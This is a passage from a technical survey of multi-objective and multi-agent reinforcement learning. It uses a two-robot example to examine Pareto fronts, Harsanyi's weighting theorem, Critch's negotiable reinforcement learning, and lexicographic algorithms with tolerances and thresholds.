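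### Newer algorithms

*Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces C-MORL, which combines weighted sums with constraints. C-MORL first trains a few policies under different fixed weights, then selects those with the most empty space around them. From each selected policy, it improves one objective at a time while the others keep at least a set share of their previous returns. If the share is 90%, a search from P2 for more clean rooms must leave A with at least 8.1 parcels. This condition needs a meaningful zero for each agent but no exchange rate.

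C-MORL had the largest average hypervolume on all ten test problems, by up to 35%, and the highest expected utility on nine. On a building-heating problem with nine objectives, three of its five competitors failed to finish within 100 hours. However, C-MORL's last step chooses from the set by weighted sum, so even if it found P3, no weights would make it select P3.

Other recent algorithms train a system that accepts any weights as input. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one network to generate a separate policy network for each set of weights. The method outperformed earlier ones on hypervolume, but it still trains on weighted sums, so it misses the same parts of the Pareto front.

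When the controller may randomize, weighted sums also cannot single out a particular mix of P2 and P4. At 1.2 points per room, where the policy with the largest sum changes from P2 to P4, every mix of the two has the same sum. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a smooth version of the Tchebycheff rule. The basic rule takes an ideal point, here (10,10), and minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from it. With equal weights, it selects a mix that uses P2 about 55% of the time and returns roughly (6.3, 6.3).

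Kubo and colleagues prove that, under the smooth version, each set of positive weights gives exactly one return vector on the front, every vector on the front is optimal for some weights, and small changes in the weights change the returns only slightly. The proofs cover small problems with known dynamics and randomized policies. A neural network version had the best average hypervolume rank on eight standard tasks. But the benchmark *GraphAllocBench* (2026) includes problems where the smooth rule still performs poorly, because the front has both gaps and regions that weighted sums cannot reach.

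### Where comparisons enter unnoticed

Li and colleagues recommend learning the Pareto front partly because differences in scale between objectives don't affect it. This is true of the exact front, but most algorithms only approximate it, and deciding which approximation is better can reintroduce comparisons between agents.

Suppose one learning program finds the robots' whole front except P5, and another finds all of it except P1. The table shows how much each program loses on three common measures when B's reward is one point per room and when it is half a point. Expected utility is the highest weighted sum of the two returns in the set, averaged over all weights from 0 to 1 on A's return, with the remaining weight on B's. The reference point for hypervolume is −1 parcels and −1 rooms.

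| Measure | Points per room | Loss without P5 | Loss without P1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance to a missing vector | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Largest distance to a missing vector | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| Expected utility | 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.167 |
| Hypervolume | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hypervolume | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Measured by distance, the program that misses P5 is better when rewards are scaled at one point per room and worse at half a point per room. Expected utility gives the opposite ranking in each case. Both measures count a point for A as equal to a point for B, so the ranking depends on the scale the programmer chooses.

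If B's points are halved and the reference point is rescaled the same way, the height of every region halves. All hypervolumes then shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of fronts stays the same. Other changes that preserve the order of an agent's preferences can change the ranking. For example, P2 alone and P3 alone both have a hypervolume of 36 above (0,0), but squaring B's numbers gives 144 for P2 and 216 for P3. Hypervolume therefore depends on strengths of preference, though it requires no common unit.

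The reference point can still favor one agent. Moving it another room below zero would double the loss from missing P1 and leave the loss from missing P5 unchanged. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Communication and Computation Co-Optimization in Non-Cooperative Federated Learning Services* (2025) measures hypervolume over the rewards of separate service providers. It first rescales each provider's rewards to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values across all the algorithms tested, so the lowest value becomes the reference point. Adding an algorithm that is very bad for one provider would move that point and could change the ranking among the other algorithms.

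Distances also affect learning. Pareto Conditioned Networks discard training episodes partly according to their distance from the best ones, and that distance adds up differences across objectives. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) further trains policies near the larger gaps in its current front, but which gaps are larger depends on the units. IPRO applies one tolerance to every agent, so a tolerance of 1 may allow an error of one parcel for one agent and one room for another. Röpke and colleagues scale returns by each agent's range during the search, and C-MORL does the same when it measures empty space. This scaling removes the dependence on units but, as in relative utilitarianism, treats one agent's full range as equal to another's.

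These comparisons are less serious than adding the rewards and keeping only the best policy. With enough training and a small enough tolerance, they mainly affect the order in which an algorithm finds policies on the front. But if training is limited, they determine which agent's preferred policies are missing from the set the user sees.

### When each agent controls only its own policy

So far one controller has directed both robots. If each robot chooses its own behavior, a joint policy on the Pareto front may be unstable, because one robot could gain by departing from it.

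*MOMALAND* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024) provides more than ten test environments for problems with several agents and several objectives. It distinguishes between team rewards, where all agents receive the same reward vector, and individual rewards, where each agent receives its own. In one environment, robots collect colored items, and each color is a separate objective. Each robot gets credit for everything the group collects under team rewards, but only for what it collects itself under individual rewards.

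The definition of the Pareto front stays the same with team rewards, but constructing the team reward can involve a comparison. In an environment where tourists choose sections of a beach, the team reward adds up the rewards from all sections, separately for crowding and for the mix of visitors. This keeps the two objectives separate but lets a gain in one section offset a loss in another.

For individual rewards, Lin, He and colleagues use the Pareto-Nash equilibrium in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025). This is a joint policy from which no agent, acting alone, can improve one of its own objectives without worsening another. They prove that one always exists in finite games if agents may randomize, and that the Pareto-Nash equilibria are exactly the ordinary Nash equilibria that result when each agent gives positive weights to its own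 objectives. Because each agent weights only its own objectives, the weights don't compare one agent's rewards with another's.

A comparison-free criterion can still select an outcome that is bad for the group. If each agent has only one objective, a Pareto-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and in the prisoner's dilemma the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. Felten and colleagues describe the equilibrium similarly, but their formal definition of a Pareto-Nash set compares whole joint policies without holding the other agents' behavior fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, that set is the Pareto front, which excludes mutual defection, so the two definitions have no outcome in common.

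Neither definition narrows the choice much when agents have several objectives of their own. In an example from Rădulescu and colleagues, two commuters each choose between a taxi and a train. The train costs 5 and takes 30 minutes. The taxi costs 20, or 10 each if shared, and takes 10 minutes. Whatever the other commuter does, the taxi is faster and the train is cheaper, so all four combinations are Pareto-Nash equilibria. All four also belong to Felten and colleagues' set.

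Felten and colleagues describe individual rewards with unknown utility functions as an open challenge, with few methods for finding the Pareto set and few established ways to evaluate them. Recent research still concentrates on the easier case, in which agents share a team reward. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) lets each agent learn its own weights for the objectives, which improved the quality of the front in its tests, but these weights only help the agents increase the shared reward.

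### Equal or incommensurable?

Even a perfect front leaves out information that the person choosing from it may need. Suppose one owner of the robots earns 1.2 times as much for a room as for a parcel. P2 and P4 then bring in the same amount, and the owner is indifferent between them. A second owner has no exchange rate and also prefers neither. The small-improvement test, based on the argument that Raz applied to careers, distinguishes the two cases. If P2 delivered one more parcel, the first owner would prefer it to P4, but the second might still have no preference. The Pareto front contains both policies for both owners, before and after the improvement.

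Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents built to optimize cannot recognize a hard choice. A weighted sum turns every pair of options into a preference or a tie. A Pareto front leaves pairs unranked, but these can include equally good options, incommensurable ones, and even pairs where one option is obviously better. For example, Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are Pareto-incomparable if cake counts as a separate objective. An agent needs to tell these cases apart because tossing a coin is reasonable between equally good options, but a serious choice between incommensurable ones may call for more thought.

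Wang agrees that a Pareto front only removes dominated options and leaves the decision to a later step, but argues that no later step in the optimization process makes the distinction either.

How well that answer works depends on who makes the later choice. Wang describes a liver transplant study that simulated hundreds of allocation rules, plotted the trade-offs and left the decision to policymakers. Policymakers can apply the small-improvement test themselves, so the test need not be built into the front. A self-driving car has to choose a path many times a second, too often for a person to review each choice. C-MORL's automatic selection by weighted sum has the same limitation, since it would treat the second owner's hard choice as a preference or a tie.

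## One AI serving several people: Pareto optimality without chosen weights

A machine that cannot consult its owners before every action needs a rule, set in advance, for choosing from the Pareto front. The main argument for making that rule a weighted sum is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how the theorem supports giving an AI system a weighted total of human preferences as its objective, then criticizes the idea on practical, political and foundational grounds.

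### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options with uncertain outcomes. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states it for reinforcement learning, where the options are policies. It has two main premises:

- Each person, and the group as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility. This requires a complete and consistent ranking that stays the same when both options are mixed in equal proportion with a third.
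- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The group's value V for a policy *p* must then be a constant plus a weighted sum of the individual values:

V(*p*) = *c* + Σ *wᵢ*Vᵢ(*p*)

To see why, take two policies that give everyone the same expected returns. The group must be indifferent between them, so its value can depend only on the return vector. Expected utility also requires the value of a coin toss between two policies to be the average of their values. Only a weighted sum of the returns plus a constant has this property. The second premise allows negative weights, but a stronger Pareto condition makes all the weights positive.

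The theorem excludes rules such as maximin. Maximin ranks P1 and P5 equally because one robot gets nothing under each, but it prefers a fair coin toss between them because each robot's expected reward is then 5. An expected-utility maximizer who is indifferent between two options cannot prefer a coin toss between them to either one.

The theorem applies to one fixed set of preferences, and the weights may change if anyone's preferences change. It is therefore compatible with Sen's impossibility result.

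### Why the weights remain undetermined

Suppose the group treats a room as worth 1.2 parcels. This could be a weight of 1.2 on B's return at one point per room, or a weight of 0.12 at ten points per room. The group makes the same choices either way, so its choices don't determine the weight separately from the unit, and "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the units. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that the theorem could not guarantee equal weights without giving meaning to the scale of each utility function. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) locates Harsanyi's interpersonal comparisons in the weights for the same reason.

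In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) set a common unit by taking a change that benefits everyone and counting it as one unit of utility for each person. For the robots, replacing P6 with a fair coin toss between P2 and P4 gains A one parcel and B 1.5 rooms. In this unit, a room is worth two-thirds of a parcel, and P2 has the largest sum. If the toss instead selects P2 three times in five, A gains 1.6 parcels and B gains one room. A room is then worth 1.6 parcels, and P4 has the largest sum. Both changes benefit both robots, so either is a valid common unit. Caradonna and Raines trace the freedom in Harsanyi's weights to this choice of unit, and show that relative utilitarianism comes from one particular unit.

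Additional conditions can fix the weights. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, require that people's identities not matter and relax one of Arrow's restrictions on which information the group may use. They obtain two forms of relative utilitarianism. One scales each person's utility by its range over the current menu, and the other by its range over all conceivable options. To defend looking beyond the menu, they give an example in which four children each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 if a fifth child dies. A simple majority favors the extra toys. Adding conceivable options in which each of the other children dies shows how little one toy matters to them. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, also derive unique weights from preferences alone. But a designer who picks one of these methods is still choosing the weights indirectly.

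Pareto optimality does not help with this choice of objective. Agarwal and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards*, observe that maximizing any strictly increasing function of the agents' average rewards gives a Pareto-optimal policy. Any policy that dominated the selected one would have a higher score. Among the six policies, different weighted sums select P2 or P4, minimizing 1/A + 1/B selects P3, and all three are Pareto optimal.

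### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) drops this assumption. It considers parties that build or buy a machine together to act for them, such as a couple who want a household robot or two nations that might otherwise race to build competing AI systems.

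Each person has a utility function and beliefs about how the world works and what the machine will observe. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree when they choose the machine's policy, before the machine starts. Each judges a policy by their own beliefs, so whether it is Pareto optimal depends on what each person expects from it.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a machine that will either split a cake or give it all to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the machine, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the color. If the machine gives the cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it. Critch proves that a machine with fixed weights cannot achieve this, because at least one person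 expects 20 or less whatever the weights are.

### Deriving the recursion

Critch's main result describes how the weights must change. The derivation has four steps:

1. The machine can choose at random between whole policies before it starts, so the pairs of expected utilities it can offer form a convex shape. A policy is therefore Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes *w*₁E₁[U₁] + *w*₂E₂[U₂] for some weights that are not negative and add up to 1. E₁ and E₂ are expectations under each person's own beliefs. (Critch's definition rules out a policy only if another is better for both people, so a weight of zero is allowed.)
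2. Imagine a hidden coin that lands heads with probability *w*₁. On heads, the world works as person 1 believes and the machine's score is U₁. On tails, the world works as person 2 believes and the score is U₂. The expected score is the weighted sum from step 1, so a Pareto-optimal policy is an optimal policy for this single imaginary problem.
3. The machine never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads after observations *o* and actions *a* is proportional to *w*₁P₁(*o* | *a*), and the probability of tails to *w*₂P₂(*o* | *a*). Here P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each person originally gave to those observations if the machine took those actions.
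4. An optimal policy for a single problem chooses each action to maximize the expected score, given everything that has happened so far.

At each point the machine therefore chooses the action *x* that maximizes

*w*₁ P₁(*o* | *a*) E₁[U₁ | *o*, *a*, *x*] + *w*₂ P₂(*o* | *a*) E₂[U₂ | *o*, *a*, *x*]

The expectations depend on the machine following the same rule afterwards, so the calculation works backward from the last action. The machine evaluates each person's goals using that person's beliefs, and multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the machine then observed. If the two people have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and Harsanyi's fixed weights remain. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a similar proof and notes that the result extends to more than two people.

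Suppose one machine runs both robots for two people. Person A wants parcels delivered, person B wants rooms cleaned, and a parcel and a room start with equal weight. Each morning's weather doesn't affect the work, but A gives rain a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.3.

| Weather | Probability for A | Probability for B | New weights, A to B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 to 1 | P2, with returns (9,4) |
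| Dry | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 to 7 | P5, with returns (0,10) |

If the machine observes rain, the weights change from 0.5 each to 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. By their own beliefs, A expects 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 parcels and B expects 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2 rooms. Both prefer this to a coin toss between P2 and P4, which gives 6 parcels and 6.5 rooms. The weather matters only because they disagree about how likely rain is. Critch and Russell compare this to a bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959.

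### What is left to bargaining

Pareto optimality determines how the weights change, and this requires no comparison between people. Rain triples A's weight relative to B's, whatever the units of the two rewards.

Pareto optimality doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch points out that maximizing one person's utility and ignoring the other's is Pareto optimal. In the weather example, the same policy is optimal whenever the starting weights make a room worth between 0.75 and 3.6 parcels. The bet therefore makes the policy less sensitive to the weights than in the original robot example, where going from one point per room to two replaced P2 with P4. But if a room is worth ten parcels, the machine chooses P5 in any weather and A gets nothing. Critch leaves the starting weights to bargaining, which must also account for what each person could get without an agreement.

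### Losing influence by being wrong

The person who predicts badly loses influence over the machine because the shift in weights settles a bet. Each person accepted the bet because it looked favorable by their own beliefs, and both would have expected less if they had refused it. The loss of influence seems unfair, since being wrong about the weather is not a reason for someone's goals to count less, but the shift is not a judgment of anyone's goals.

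This explains why both would sign the agreement, but not why the loser would keep to it. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tests the recursion in a small grid world with two goals. Person 1 wants the machine to reach goal 1 and correctly believes that its moves always succeed. Person 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move fails with probability 0.2. The machine first heads for goal 2, but turns toward goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success multiplies person 1's relative weight by 1/0.8, so eight successes increase it about sixfold.

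Desai and colleagues then simulated the losing person's expected reward at each stage, and person 2's fell sharply after the turn. In a second run, where moves could fail, the first failure reduced person 1's weight to zero because person 1 had considered failure impossible, and the machine never headed for goal 1 again. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the agreement works only if people remain willing to honor it once they know who has won.

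Pitis points out another problem, which is that the bet can be bad for the group if the machine has more information than the people it serves. Suppose the machine correctly estimates the chance of rain at 0.5. The policy in the table then returns 4.5 parcels and 7 rooms on average. Choosing P2 a quarter of the time and P4 otherwise would return 4.5 parcels and 7.75 rooms. By the machine's probabilities, this mix dominates the policy that A and B agreed on. Pitis suggests trying to unify people's probabilities, and notes that using the machine's probabilities for everyone would restore Harsanyi's theorem. But A and B would then have to accept a policy that at least one of them thinks is worse than the bet.

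Economists had already found this kind of conflict. Peitler and Schlag describe Philippe Mongin's proof that, when people's beliefs differ, a group generally cannot both satisfy the Pareto condition and maximize expected utility with a single set of beliefs. Later proposals weaken one requirement or the other. Critch's machine satisfies the Pareto condition but does not use a single set of beliefs.

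The recursion also depends on people reporting their beliefs honestly. In the weather example, A can gain by falsely reporting a 0.3 chance of rain, matching B. The weights then never change and the machine always chooses P2, so A gets 9 parcels instead of an expected 8.1, and B gets 4 rooms instead of an expected 8.2. This suggests that the method may not discourage cheating, although one reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published Desai and colleagues' paper, thought it would because accurate predictions increase a person's weight. Another reviewer doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough, and argued that they often prefer a fairer outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favors someone else.

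### Later extensions

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies how a robot serving several people can get them to reveal their preferences honestly. People first do some work that benefits them and shows the robot what they want. The robot then acts to increase the sum of their payoffs. Under the proposed mechanism, no one can gain by misrepresenting their preferences, whatever the others do. But adding the payoffs requires a common unit, so the method assumes the relative weights that Critch left to bargaining.

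Pitis extends Harsanyi's theorem to people who discount the future at different rates, and finds that the weights must again change over time. In one example, an agent chooses each day between play, worth 0.5 with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Playing once and then working forever has the highest total value, 3.20. But if the agent makes a new plan every morning with the original weights, it plays every day and gets a total of 1.00, less than the 3.00 from always working. To follow its original plan, it must multiply each weight by that objective's discount factor every day. On the second day, play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works. Pitis proves that, in general, no reward that depends only on the current situation and action can combine such objectives consistently, so the agent has to remember how the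 weights have changed.

Other work drops the assumption that people can rank every pair of options. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) represents each person, and the group, by a set of utility functions. A person considers one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in their set agrees, and otherwise may reserve judgment. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon showed in 2015 that, under the usual Pareto condition, each of the group's functions must be a weighted sum of one function from each person. If A and B have one function each, the group recovers Pareto dominance by keeping every possible pair of weights, and Harsanyi's weighted sum by keeping only one pair.

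The usual condition is too weak when people themselves are undecided. Suppose A cannot decide whether to count parcels or their total weight, and B cannot decide between rooms and floor area. Taking one measure from each person gives four combinations. The group could keep a single weighted sum of parcels and rooms, and so rank options that both people had left unranked. To prevent this, Kurata and Nakamura add the condition that if nobody considers one lottery at least as good as another, the group must not do so either. They prove that if everyone's utility functions agree that some outcome is better than some other, this condition requires the group to keep at least one weighted sum for each of the four combinations. The condition does not fix the weights, which can differ between combinations.

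## Lexicographic reinforcement learning and priority among agents

A designer who cannot justify any weights can instead rank the rewards by importance and apply a lexicographic rule, which uses each reward only to break ties on the ones before it. Multiplying a reward by a positive number changes neither its ties nor the order in which it ranks the options, so the rule needs no exchange rate. For the two robots, it gives P1 when A comes first and P5 when B comes first, the same results as dictatorship.

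Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed a family of algorithms that learn such policies by trial and error. The algorithms are meant for a single agent with ranked goals, such as a robot that follows Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, but they work the same way if one controller directs several agents and each reward belongs to a different agent.

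### Filtering actions by one reward at a time

The value-based version is a form of Q-learning that keeps a separate table, Qᵢ(*s,a*), for each reward. In every situation, it chooses an action as follows:

1. Find the highest Q₁ among the available actions, and drop every action that falls short of it by more than a tolerance τ.
2. Among the remaining actions, find the highest Q₂ and drop every action more than τ below it.
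3. Continue through the other rewards, then choose at random among the actions that are left.

The learning update changes only in how it estimates the future value of reward *i*. The program takes the maximum of Qᵢ over only those actions that pass the filters for the more important rewards. Otherwise B's table would include value from future actions that the program will never take because they are bad for A.

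The tolerance is needed because learned estimates are noisy. Two actions that are equally good for A might have estimates of 8.01 and 7.99. With a tolerance of zero, the program would drop the second action, and B's reward would have no influence on the choice. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses a similar filter but sets the tolerance to zero for the last reward, since no later reward could benefit from it.

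Skalse and colleagues prove that their program converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- There are finitely many situations and actions.
- The rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the episode.
- For each situation and action, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares do not, which requires trying every action in every situation infinitely often.
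- The tolerance is above zero but smaller than the smallest gap |*qᵢ(s,a)* − *qᵢ(s,a′)*| between the true values of any two actions, for any reward in any situation.

Skalse and colleagues call the last condition "quite strong", because nobody knows the smallest gap before learning. Taken literally, no tolerance can meet it when two actions tie on some reward, because the smallest gap is then zero. Yet a less important reward matters only when actions tie. Their appendix discusses tied actions, so they presumably mean the smallest gap above zero. The tolerance must then be too small to allow any real loss. If the six joint policies are six actions in a single situation, the smallest gap is one parcel or one room, so the tolerance must be below 1 and the program still selects P1 or P5.

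The guarantee is weaker for larger tolerances. In the long run, each of the first two rewards falls short of its lexicographically optimal level by at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The tolerance applies to every action, so small losses add up. If each reward belongs to a different agent, the first agent could lose up to 100 units when τ = 1 and γ = 0.99. The third agent's loss has no such bound, because a looser filter can let through an action that is slightly better on the second reward and arbitrarily bad on the third.

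### Policy gradients with Lagrange multipliers

Filtering requires a list of every possible action, which does not exist for something like a steering angle. Skalse and colleagues therefore also adapt policy gradient methods, which adjust the parameters θ of a policy in whatever direction increases its return. For reward *i*, the problem is to maximize Kᵢ(θ) while keeping Kⱼ(θ) ≥ *kⱼ* − τ for every more important reward *j*. Here K measures performance, and *kⱼ* is the level that training on reward *j* has already reached. The program combines the goal and the constraints in one formula:

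Lᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ λⱼ (Kⱼ − *kⱼ* + τ)

Each λⱼ is a Lagrange multiplier that rises while reward *j* is below its minimum and falls, though never below zero, while reward *j* is above it. The program trains on all the rewards at once but learns more slowly from the less important ones, so the more important ones settle first.

At any moment, the program is therefore maximizing a weighted sum whose weights come from the constraints. Suppose A comes first and must keep at least nine parcels. The program maximizes B + λA, and P2 is best for any λ between 5/6 and 4 rooms per parcel. If A must keep all ten, λ must be at least 4. The multiplier λ is an exchange rate between the robots, but the program computes it from the priority order, so the designer doesn't have to supply it.

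This version has the same convergence guarantee as the policy gradient method it builds on. It reaches a local optimum when built on A2C and comes close to a global one when built on PPO, with an error that shrinks as the neural networks get wider.

### Results on safety tasks

In random problems with 256 or 512 situations and four actions, learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards. The main experiments used three tasks, each with a safety cost and a performance reward, and ran each algorithm ten times. The lexicographic algorithms minimized the cost first, while three competitors, RCPO, AproPO and VaR_AC, had to meet explicit limits.

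| Task | RCPO's cost limit | Results |
|---|---|---|
| CartSafe: balance a pole on a cart without leaving a safe region | 10 | The value-based version earned the most reward of the safer policies. The policy gradient versions reduced cost further and earned less. |
| GridNav: reach a goal while avoiding unsafe squares, with a 10% chance of a random move at each step | 5 | The value-based version was the safest but earned no reward. The policy gradient versions were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC and earned the most. |
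| Intersection: drive through dense traffic, with 10 points for arriving and a cost of 1 per collision | 1 | Every algorithm had about the same collision cost as a random driver. A2C's lexicographic version and RCPO earned the most reward of the algorithms that considered cost. |

Strict priority can produce a program that achieves nothing but safety, as the safest program did in GridNav. In Intersection, the first goal, avoiding collisions, was too hard to learn, so the programs improved on the second, reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but it defeats the purpose of putting safety first.

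### Thresholds and the Bellman equation

A tolerance is measured from the best available result, while a threshold is a fixed level above which more of a reward doesn't count. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) gives the example of a journey, where "at most 20% slower than the fastest route" is a tolerance and "within 30 minutes" is a threshold. In the robot example, a tolerance of one parcel and a threshold of nine parcels both select P2. If a seventh policy with returns (20,0) became available, the tolerance would leave only that policy, while the threshold would still select P2.

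Thresholds make learning harder. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, under which an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. This works if the best next action depends only on the current situation. With a threshold, it also depends on the rewards so far. If A has delivered the required nine parcels by noon, the controller should turn to B's rooms. But A's table includes only future parcels, so its value may be five, which is below the threshold, and the controller keeps delivering parcels.

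Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a maze where the main objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid penalty squares. Suppose the goal is worth 1, the threshold is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. When the program is two steps from the goal, its best action is worth only 0.9, which is below the threshold, so it takes the shortest route and ignores the penalties. Without discounting, every action that leaves the goal within reach is worth 1, so the program may never reach it.

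*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) identifies a further flaw in the original thresholded algorithm from 1998. The algorithm caps values at the threshold and then calculates earlier estimates from the capped values. Suppose the threshold is 9 and a step with a reward of −2 leads to a return of 12. The step is worth 10, which meets the threshold, but the algorithm caps the 12 at 9 and calculates 9 − 2 = 7, which is below the threshold.

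One remedy is to include the relevant history in the situation. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) does this by recording the worst cost so far when costs depend on the worst moment of a trip. The Bellman equation then holds again, but the agent has many more situations to learn. Tercan and Prabhu use policy gradients instead. They tested two mazes of the kinds that thresholded Q-learning fails to solve, and 7 of 10 training runs in one and 4 of 10 in the other produced policies with a 90% success rate.

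### LPPG-RL

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, object that earlier methods for continuous actions need thresholds fitted to the scale of each reward. Their method computes a gradient *gᵢ* for each reward, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that increases the reward fastest. It then finds the update *d* closest to the gradient of the least important reward that satisfies *gᵢ* · *d* ≥ 0 for every reward, so a small step does not make any of the more important rewards worse. Multiplying a reward by ten makes its gradient ten times longer but allows the same updates. To keep training from stalling, each update considers only the *N* most important rewards, with *N* chosen at random. The search for *d* ran up to 20 times faster than with general-purpose software.

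In one test, a simulated robot had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle, reach a green goal and reach a red goal, in that order of priority. The table shows average returns over ten runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Stay on map | Avoid obstacle | Green goal | Red goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu's method | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246 (failed) |
| Skalse and colleagues' method with PPO | 100 | −10 (failed) | 753 | 382 (failed) |
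| LPPG-RL with PPO | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

Only LPPG-RL completed all four tasks, but it ranks last in a strict lexicographic comparison because it has the lowest score for staying on the map, the top priority. Qiu and colleagues attribute the lost points to random exploration left over from training, and they judge each method by the tasks it completes. Their approach is sensible, but it replaces the strict order with thresholds.

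Reversing the order of the two goals, which lie symmetrically behind the obstacle, gave a return of 591 for the red goal and 426 for the green one. If the goals belonged to two agents, each would get about 590 when ranked first and between 426 and 459 when ranked second.

### A trade-off in one agent's units

A tolerance of one unit changes the robots' outcome from P1 to P2 if A comes first, and from P5 to P4 if B does. Larger tolerances reach the rest of the Pareto front.

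| Policy selected | Tolerance with A first (parcels) | Tolerance with B first (rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | below 1 | 10 or more |
| P2 | 1 to just under 4 | 6 to just under 10 |
| P3 | 4 to just under 7 | 4 to just under 6 |
| P4 | 7 to just under 10 | 1 to just under 4 |
| P5 | 10 or more | below 1 |

Like an exchange rate, the tolerance determines how A's reward is traded for B's, and it can even select P3, which no weighted sum can. But it limits only what A can lose and ignores how much B gains. With a tolerance of one parcel, A gives up a parcel for four more rooms, and would also give it up for a hundredth of a room. Rescaling B's reward has no effect, so formally the rule doesn't compare the agents' rewards. Still, someone has to choose between a tolerance of one parcel and a tolerance of four, and the only reason to choose four is that B's gain seems worth the larger loss to A.

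The tolerance also depends on A's units. If A's programmer awards ten points per parcel, a tolerance of one point is a tenth of a parcel, and the program selects P1 again. A percentage tolerance avoids this but requires a meaningful zero. A tolerance of 10% of A's best return selects P2, but if A received 90 extra points under every policy, the same 10% tolerance would allow a loss of ten parcels and select P5.

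A tolerance also fails to provide a consistent ranking. If policies with returns (10,0), (9,1) and (8,2) are compared in pairs with a tolerance of one parcel, the second beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third. The algorithms avoid this cycle by measuring the tolerance from the best available policy, so adding a policy can change their choice.

Without a tolerance, agents later in the order almost never affect which policy is chosen. A's return is different under each of the six policies, so P1 is chosen regardless of B's returns. Returns counted in whole parcels can at least tie. Expected returns are averages that may differ only slightly, such as 9.31 and 9.32, so two policies with different effects rarely tie exactly. Safety goals are an exception because many policies can tie at zero collisions, the best possible result, and the choice among them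 then depends on the next reward.

### Ranking objectives and ranking agents

Designers often have a reason for ranking one objective above another. *LexiSafe* (2026) puts safety above performance when a program learns from recorded data. In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026), a robot relaxes a less important requirement only after meeting the more important ones as well as possible. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a ranking to language models, on the principle that a gain on a lower-priority reward cannot make up for a loss on a higher one. A designer can defend these rankings by explaining why, for example, a collision matters more than a delay, but the fact that one reward belongs to agent A and the other to agent B is no such reason for ranking them.

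An algorithm can rank objectives without ranking agents. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences*, Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian (2025) plan collision-free routes for robots with ranked objectives, such as human safety first, then delivery time, then energy use. Their algorithm plans each robot's route separately and looks for the earliest collision. It then creates two versions of the plan, each barring a different one of the two robots from that place at that moment, and continues from the version with the lexicographically lowest cost. On some maps with three objectives, it solved cases with up to 35 robots, while its competitors failed beyond 25. With four or more objectives, it was the only method to solve any cases, and it handled up to ten objectives.

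However, Rustagi and colleagues add up each cost over all the robots before comparing plans. A minute therefore counts the same for every robot, and a long detour for one is acceptable if it saves the others more time in total. This is reasonable for a fleet with one owner, but it is a unit comparison, because it weighs one robot's losses against the others' gains.

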